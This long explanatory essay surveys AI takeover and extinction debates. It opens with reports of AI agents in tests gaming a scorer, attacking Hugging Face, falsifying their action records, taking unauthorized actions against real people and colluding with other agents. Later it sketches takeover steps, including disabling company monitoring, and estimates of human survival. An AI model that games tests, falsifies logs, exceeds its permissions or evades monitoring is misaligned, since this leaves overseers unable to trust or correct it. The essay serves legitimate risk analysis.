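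Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had a task that a mistake in the test had made impossible. Within hours they found a general way to obtain the right answers, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, which the investigators believe it was not set up to do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records that the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

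The investigators were at OpenAI for only six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates. The general picture, however, is based on more than a thousand full records of what the agents did. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say that, apart from exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

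The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not general rates of misbehaviour, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

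In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. Scientific American reported that AISI found no evidence of harm and that the agents had not broken out of their test environments. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had also made mistakes in setting up some of the tasks, which made them appear to the agents to have no legitimate solution. These mistakes can't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs an agent acted similarly when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it does not yet know how far the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

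In both incidents, AI agents went well beyond what their operators had allowed, deceived or tried to deceive, and cooperated with other agents without being told to. This supports a modest version of the premise about training. Developers wanted agents that solve the task as intended, but at least in these conditions they got some that sought a passing result by other means. The incidents also fit the view of Barnett and colleagues, who said in 2025 that the most plausible dangers had precedents in existing systems and gave reward gaming as an example.

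The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. Agents gained access and information because these were useful for the task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But Cotra, one of the three investigators, reports in the personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own task to produce information for the group, and that several that volunteered ended their runs early. An agent that put its own continuation above everything else would not do that. The behaviour looks more like loyalty to a shared project, which could be a worse problem for anyone hoping that AIs will check one another.

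Neither investigation found any intent to kill people, or anything close to the ability to kill everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, and people were not an obstacle to that as they might be to an AI trying to rule the world.

Cotra nevertheless says that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an impression of a distance nobody can measure. Her account of the remaining steps is more useful. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then disable the company's monitoring, recruit newer and stronger models, and gain influence over its research as people hand more of it to AI. By the time governments and armies depended on those systems, the agents might be able to seize power by force. This sequence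 doesn't require an overnight leap to superintelligence, so most of what Pope and Christiano say about smooth progress doesn't refute it. It does require agents that pursue a concealed aim for months, and she says the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game.

For now, the July incidents favour Christiano and Barnett on the question of correction. Misaligned behaviour appeared in systems too weak to do lasting damage, people noticed it, and developers and testers could study it. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of the alarm. But the agents had been active for up to three days before that, and AISI noticed them through its general security monitoring because it was not monitoring the test itself. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. The agents at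 OpenAI directed their deception at an automatic scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have directed it at human investigators. She is not sure people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

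## Whether an AI that took over would leave anyone alive

An AI could take permanent control of the world and still leave most people alive. Human conquerors usually spare most of the people they conquer, because they want taxpayers, soldiers and servants. A superintelligence with enough robots would have no use for any of these, so it would need another reason to let people live.

### What total indifference would lead to

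*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers why an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people might kill them. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Living things also store energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that wants to spread through space has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of its reach. Extra energy at the start would help it reach more of them.

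Soares argues that an AI would harvest Earth's plants and animals for energy as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. The rest of the solar system holds vastly more energy, but the AI could mine asteroids and harvest the biosphere too. People would not be safe even if it got its power elsewhere, since an AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a *Dyson sphere*) would leave Earth to freeze.

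Christiano, replying under the post, thinks rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible danger. It could ruin the climate long before anyone enclosed the Sun. Factories and computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so enough of them would make Earth too hot for people, even if the AI wasn't trying to harm anyone.

Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The second could threaten the first even if the people themselves did not, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all forever. I think this is his weakest point. One reader replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using little more than the resources it takes to feed the humans. Another suggested that it could destroy our technology, since eight billion people without computers or factories would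 not build a rival soon, though most of them would probably starve.

Being useful to the AI would not protect people for long either. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and Soares points out that many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes horses. An AI that could rearrange matter well enough could turn a human worker into something that worked better and without pay.

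This argument is convincing if an AI has effectively all the power, wants more resources and has no reason at all to keep people alive. Even people who think extinction is the less likely outcome of a takeover mostly accept it. Soares says in the same discussion that the argument alone is not enough to show that everyone will probably die, because that conclusion also requires an AI with no concern for people at all.

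### How little it would cost to spare people

Christiano mainly objects that Soares never says how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guesses it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. He thinks that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by something closer to a month than a year. If the resources within reach dwindle steadily over about ten billion years, a one-month delay would lose roughly one part in 120 billion of them, which is within his range.

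Christiano argues that sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference about people would matter more than those resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like people's, and finds it hard to be confident that none of them would concern the civilisation that made it.

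He still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50 percent. He thinks the most likely reason is war between AIs. A few days' delay to spare people would hardly matter to an AI that already controls everything, but it could be a serious setback for one racing a rival. Weaker AIs might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because they had no other way to stop people from fighting back. Others might have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into a data centre, or might just dislike humans. So the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people works best for an AI that has already won, and is much weaker for one still fighting for control.

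In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but argues that it still wouldn't do so. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking a superintelligence to let that light through to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a request he says Arnault would refuse.

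This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare people just because doing so would take little of its resources. But a rich man who won't give a stranger $77 will very rarely kill him to get $77, and the people on Earth already have their sunlight. Whether an AI would distinguish between refusing a gift and taking what somebody needs to live depends on its values, which are what the dispute is about.

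A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, makes what I think is a better objection. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of his fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise sincerely prefer a world with people in it, but want the extra galaxy more.

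Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a tiny fixed share of its resources however many it had. He concedes that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the people who are using some of it now. But humans often care about more than that, and he says even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

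The fact that keeping humans alive would take few resources therefore helps only if the AI has this particular kind of concern. Greenblatt thinks it fairly natural for an AI to respect the wishes of beings who already exist, even if its developers do no more alignment work than selling a product requires. Another commenter calls this a very narrow target and says that anyone who could expect to hit it would have solved 90 percent of the alignment problem. Humans show that minds can have such a preference, but they are only one example, and they acquired it through a history that no AI shares.

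### When slight concern produces something else

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans. He doesn't count it as human survival if the AI satisfies that preference with an improved copy. A commenter on Greenblatt's post remarks that a person who wants a pet may be content with a soft toy. An AI might likewise find something similar to humans that suited it better than humans do.

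In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still, given the power, remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter them first.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI does want "free people getting what they want", and will spend a billionth of the universe on it. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might scan everybody's brain and run the copies on an isolated computer, where the first to master the system becomes permanent dictator. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode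 worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that an AI would never come to care in any of these ways.

The examples are much better evidence against a good future than against a future with people in it. Humans stuck with the morality of the 2020s, or whose culture an AI quietly steered, would be disempowered but alive. People might well not survive the worm paradise or the fatal wish. The whole list is a concern for someone who wants a flourishing civilisation, but someone who mainly wants people to live can disregard a good part of it.

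Brain scans are the hardest case. Greenblatt counts an *upload*, a digital copy of a person's mind, as that person's death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection. He also counts it as death if people are altered without their consent so heavily that they become extremely different. Many people would reject even a comfortable digital life, and a person whose scan is stored but never run isn't living.

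### Trade with people and with others

A more hopeful idea is that people could make a deal while they still have something to offer, letting an AI grow more powerful in return for a promise to leave them a share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It. They think that human honour is an accident of evolution that training is unlikely to reproduce, and that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promise once it had received people's help.

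People can't check whether the AI will keep its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a buyer who is offered a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A dealer who can see that the buyer knows nothing about engines will offer a broken car. Even if the AI is sincere when it makes the promise, its far more capable successor might not keep it, just as an adult might not feel bound by a promise he made at age four.

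AIs may be able to make more reliable agreements with each other than with humans. MIRI researchers wrote a program called FairBot for a game in which each player can read the other's code. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and the researchers showed that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is different. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make agreements with each other, and they might enforce them in a similar way, but humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to take part.

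This shows that an AI would have no incentive to keep its word to people, but it does not rule out an AI that keeps its word because it values doing so, at least when that takes a billionth of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training might produce some preference about promises, but that it would be as far from real promise-keeping as a taste for ice cream is from having children.

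The AI might instead spare people because someone else would give it something in return. It could one day meet aliens who wanted living humans or their stored brain scans. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which agents who never meet each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, humans who kept control of their AI in some other part of reality could run simulations of AIs that had apparently just conquered their makers, and reward the ones that showed mercy. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might decide that mercy was safer. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which defends the idea, traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

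Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that we shouldn't expect an AI to leave humanity even a few stars on such grounds. Somebody would have to give the AI something it wants in exchange, he argues, and whoever could do that would have countless other uses for the same resources. He finds it plausible that an AI would keep brain scans to sell to aliens, but he expects most versions of that plan to include a step that people would ordinarily call dying. He also says that ending up in an alien zoo is not what people have in mind when they ask why an AI would kill us.

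Greenblatt is more optimistic about these buyers, and much of his case depends on them. He guessed that 60 percent of the AI's slight motive to keep people alive would come from trade and 40 percent from real kindness. A commenter answered that some buyers might want humans frozen in their present state, or only as curiosities, and that stored scans would appeal to the widest range of customers. Greenblatt thinks that providing living people would burden the AI only slightly more than providing scans, since the main burden either way is the time spent gathering people up. Nobody has any evidence about what distant aliens would pay for, and I don't see how anyone who wants people to live could put much trust in this argument.

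An AI might also keep humans alive to learn from them. Humanity is the only civilisation known to have built an AI, and studying it might help the AI predict other civilisations. But recordings would provide most of that information and a small group of people would provide nearly all the rest, so curiosity would give the AI little reason to spare the other eight billion.

### Greenblatt's estimates

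In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then living to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25 percent. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

Both figures assume a takeover, which he defines as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developer's intentions and outside the control of any other human group. Power gained through deals that the AIs then honour does not count. Extinction means the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. The figures combine three causes.

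| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or might be racing each other. They might also neglect to protect people, as human organisations seldom do anything well that matters to them only a tiny bit. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance that the motive exists and is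 enough, which he rounds to 70. Some AIs might care about people much more than slightly, or not want rapid growth at all, and allowing for this leaves about a 25 percent chance of mass death from industry.

The number of people who would die during the takeover is harder to guess. Greenblatt points out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI gathering power slowly might gain nothing from a massacre that put everyone else on guard. Commenters replied that an AI, unlike coup leaders, would not need a population to rule.

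These numbers have changed over time. In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered it to 20 percent. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he became a little less optimistic, raising the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent and putting the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 percent.

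Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that a takeover would often kill an intermediate share of humanity. He argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. His overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives 29 percent to extinction or a tiny remnant in captivity, 8 percent to an AI killing between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent to fewer deaths than that. He says this implies that about 89 percent of people would die in a takeover. That figure follows if only the first two groups count as takeovers and half of the people die in the second. This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt's definition includes, so Levin's 89 percent and Greenblatt's 50 percent differ partly because the two are counting different things.

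### Extinction risk and expected deaths

The chance of extinction and the expected number of deaths can differ a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover is 30 percent, that half of takeovers kill everyone, and that the other half kill a quarter of all people. The chance of extinction is then half of 30 percent, or 15 percent. The average takeover kills 62.5 percent of people, so the expected share killed is 30 percent of that, or 18.75 percent, which is 1.5 billion out of eight billion people.

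Suppose that in the worst cases the AI keeps one percent of people alive in a reserve. The chance of extinction falls from 15 percent to zero, but the expected share of people killed only falls from 18.75 to 18.6 percent. For someone who wants most people to live, almost nothing has improved. Halving the chance of takeover to 15 percent would halve both the chance of extinction and the expected share killed.

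Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 percent of people on average or 90 percent. He is right about any measure that causes no deaths. Cutting the chance of takeover by ten percentage points would save 200 million people in expectation at the lower figure and 720 million at the higher, and either would justify an enormous effort. Some of that effort could go into preventing failed takeover attempts, which he notes could kill many people even if a later attempt succeeded anyway.

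The disagreement matters more when preventing a takeover is itself dangerous. A policy might cut the chance of takeover by the same ten points but raise the risk of war between great powers enough to cause 320 million expected deaths. It would prevent more than twice as many deaths as it causes if a takeover would kill 90 percent of people, but fewer than it causes if a takeover would kill 25 percent. In the second case, somebody whose only aim is that most people live should oppose the policy. A longtermist might still support it in both cases.

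## Whether extinction is feasible and how likely people think it is

People often ask how AI might kill everyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) answer with five short stories, one for each kind of killer. (Andrew Critch is the researcher who uses "existential risk" only for extinction, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto.) They use *omnicide* to mean the killing of all or almost all people, the outcome that notkilleveryoneism aims to prevent.

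### Whose intent lies behind the killing

Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether anyone meant to kill. If so, they ask whether it was a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself.

| Whose intent | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Machines take over the economy, farmland goes to solar panels because that pays better, and most people starve |
| A state's | Countries give automated drones fixed rules for retaliation, and small border violations escalate into a world war |
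| An institution's | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and a desperate one uses a biological weapon |
| An individual's | A small group that wants humanity to end plans its attack with AI |
| The AI's | Two AI systems seize power with human help and exterminate the survivors once machines can run the economy alone |

The list is exhaustive because every killing is either intended or not, and if only people and AIs can have intentions, any intent must belong to a person or an AI. People can act for a state, another organization, or themselves. A scenario can fit several categories, for instance if a government orders a massacre and the AI that carries it out has its own reasons for killing. Critch and Tsimerman then use the first category in the table that fits, so the last category holds only cases in which no human meant to kill.

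Extinction counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. In the second story, nobody wants the whole world dead, but the killing began as an attack on enemies. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them too.

The line between "nobody's" and "the AI's" is less clear. The machines in the first story kill human protesters as pests, which sounds deliberate. In the last story, the AIs harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel, which is what Soares expects from an indifferent AI. An AI that knows its project will kill everyone and goes ahead anyway could arguably go in either category, so two people could sort the same disaster differently, even though the list is complete.

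The taxonomy doesn't estimate how likely any of its five categories is. It leaves out harms short of omnicide, as well as extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman also propose no solutions, because preventing omnicide requires somebody to have the power to prevent it, and who that should be is a political question.

Making AI obey its operators would address the last category and perhaps part of the first, but not the three in which people intend to kill.

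### RAND's study of three known methods

The last few people would be hard to kill, which a story about who might kill everyone can easily leave out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs its own argument, separate from the argument for catastrophe. People live far apart in very different conditions, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, with separate evidence for each.

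A May 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They did not examine whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count a collapse of civilization that left survivors.

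They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter and could rebuild.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in the pathogen scenario but "cannot rule out the possibility". A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He still considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

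The third method, deliberately heating the planet, produced the most worrying result. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its own hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how an AI would be instrumental in causing it. Whoever tried it would have to hide an enormous industrial effort from international monitoring.

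The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed with any of these methods:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without intending to.

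RAND concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and is not plausible unless somebody is trying to cause it, but that nobody can rule it out. Its researchers, who were avowed sceptics, looked at three methods of causing extinction and found that one might refute their hypothesis and that they couldn't dismiss another. A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), makes these findings sound more reassuring than they are by saying the researchers thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out.

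The claim that extinction could not happen by accident applies only to the three methods RAND studied. Those methods do not include the side effects of an economy run by machines, which Critch and Tsimerman's first story describes. Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk from a takeover, and RAND's study gives no reason to lower that number.

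### Whether unknown methods change the answer

In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods humans already know. The group thought RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they are.

This logic is sound. A single working method would prove that extinction is feasible, but ruling out three methods doesn't rule out a fourth. The possibility of a fourth method isn't evidence that one exists, either. A commenter under the reply pointed out that even a rogue AI would have limited tools, and asked why the reply hadn't begun with a counterexample. The answer in the comments was that an AI already in control could order one part of the population to kill the other, or have a few people build weapons to use against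 everyone. Both examples assume that the AI has already taken over. RAND's study can show that some routes to extinction are hard, but it can't set an upper limit on the danger from a superintelligence.

The Observatory's second objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on unknown weapons. Conquerors rarely begin by killing everybody. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 in the country. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill the population later, by any method and at any speed.

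This weakens most of the obstacles that RAND found, because isolated communities, international monitoring and the need for secrecy protect people only while they can still resist. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and an AI would first need something equivalent. After a complete takeover, it almost certainly could kill everyone, and people's lives would depend on whether it had a reason to.

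One of RAND's four requirements, that the AI can keep running without human maintainers, still protects people to some extent. An AI that runs on electricity from power stations with human staff can't kill the staff without shutting itself down. This should hold until machines can maintain themselves, which may take a long time or a short one.

The same disagreement came up in September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned in public that AI could kill everyone. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News asked both sides how this could happen. Soares said he means literally everyone and considers this the most likely outcome. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought a much smarter system could trick people into doing the physical work. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology,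 replied that laboratory biology is so sensitive to small errors that most attempts fail. If it weren't, he said, drug design would be easy.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone, but people can check whether AI systems are acquiring the abilities on RAND's list. So far the evidence is that they haven't acquired enough. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

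### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk from the opposite direction, by listing the ways in which humanity could survive. They call these "survival stories", and there are four:

- *Technical plateau:* AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Ban:* it could become that powerful, but people stop the research that would get it there.
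- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, and people succeed in giving it values that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* some powerful AIs have bad aims, but people can reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity survives if at least one story comes true, so doom requires all four to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of doom is the product of the four chances of failure. If each story has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of doom is about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is about 41 percent. Both a fairly hopeful person and a fairly gloomy one could therefore arrive at a chance of doom that isn't negligible. Near-certainty is harder to reach, since a person who puts doom at 95 percent would have to give each story an almost 99 percent chance of failing.

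But the failures are probably not independent. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, a hard kind where each story fails 80 percent of the time and an easy kind where each fails 20 percent of the time. Each story still fails half the time, just as before, but the chance that all four fail is the average of 41 percent and 0.16 percent, or about 21 percent. That is more than three times the risk if the failures were independent. Racing between companies could be a common cause of failure, since it would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for both alignment and oversight.

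Dependence can also help. Cappelen and colleagues discuss *accident leveraging*, which means using the alarm after an AI accident to get a ban passed. If failures of oversight cause accidents that people survive, they make the ban more likely to succeed. The possible range is wide:

| Chance that each story fails | Doom if the failures are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
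| 50% | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 20% | 80% |

The highest figure applies if the four stories all succeed or fail together, and the lowest if their successes overlap as little as possible. If each story has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 80 percent, which leaves at least a 20 percent chance that nothing saves humanity.

A user can avoid assuming independence by estimating each story's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. They would estimate how likely a ban is to fail if there is no plateau, then how likely alignment is to fail if there is neither a plateau nor a ban. Multiplying the estimates is then correct, however the stories affect one another. These conditions also prevent anyone from halving the estimated risk by splitting one story into two and giving the second an even chance of failing.

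The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may leave out some survival stories, in which case the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. He suggested a world with many superintelligent AIs, in which the well-meaning ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story and agree that, in principle, their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare themselves to a host who has listed every obvious reason a friend might miss a party, and who would find it odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

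The comparison is too generous to their method, because hosts have given many parties and know why guests stay home, while nobody has watched a civilization survive superintelligence. Adding a fifth story that failed half the time would cut the 41 percent to about 20. They do give reasons to doubt that this story would succeed so often. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the bad ones might find it easy to kill people even with good ones around, and the good ones might be weaker because of the effort they put into being safe.

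An estimate of the risk of death should include another story, in which all four fail but the AIs that take over let people live. If the failure of all four means a takeover of the kind Greenblatt describes, multiplying a 41 percent chance of doom by his 25 percent figure gives about a 10 percent chance of extinction.

### What researchers and forecasters say

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its October 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part. The survey included several differently worded questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one, which asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly severe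 and permanent disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) adds that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of those surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

This question sets no deadline and also counts a future in which everyone is alive but powerless, so the answers can't show how many researchers expect AI to kill people. A newer survey may better reflect current opinion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the series, mentions a 2024 round, but its results had not been published as of October 2025.

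Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, the median was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend a talk about existential risk. Its question also specified "unimpeded" AI development, and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys.

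Professional forecasters disagree just as much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two forecasts that the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses in her book *Prophecy*. In a 2022 study, 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent.

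The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) uses AI systems as forecasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

These numbers attracted little public attention until September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that leading AI researchers routinely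 argue over such odds.

| Who | When | What they were estimating | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters and other experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| The same study | 2022 | An AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
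| Nine expert forecasters | 2023 | An AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

The different questions explain only some of the disagreement. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10 percent, so his estimate for extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' question, must also be above 10 percent. That is at least 26 times their estimate. For the same reason, he must be more worried than the median researcher of 2023. The superforecasters gave their forecasts before the recent advances, which may explain part of the gap.

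Coxon gave no probability and said only that people believed extinction *could* happen by the end of this decade. Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036. The Irish Times nevertheless combined the two posts into a single forecast, a more than 10 percent chance that everyone would be dead by 2030, and attributed it to the whistleblower.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Vermeer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says the estimates are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because each one relies on untestable assumptions about the events that would lead to extinction. Véliz takes the wide variation among the estimates as a sign that nobody has a clue.

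Several people responded to the September posts by questioning whether AI researchers can estimate the risk of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that the researchers are attaching probabilities to something they have no framework for estimating. Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, thinks most of them know very little about the fields an AI would have to draw on to kill people. He thought Coxon was exaggerating how soon it might happen, but found Coxon's account disconcerting and plausible. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that interviewers assumed that people who build AI must know best. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

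The critics are right that these figures have no track record behind them. Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more honest by having forecasters predict something measurable by a deadline, then waiting to see whether they were right. This can't work for extinction. AIRO, in which Tetlock takes part, partly gets around the problem by also forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. If its forecasters do well on those, there is a little more reason to trust their forecasts of larger ones. But the smaller disasters might have different causes, so a good record would be only weak evidence about the chance that AI kills everyone.

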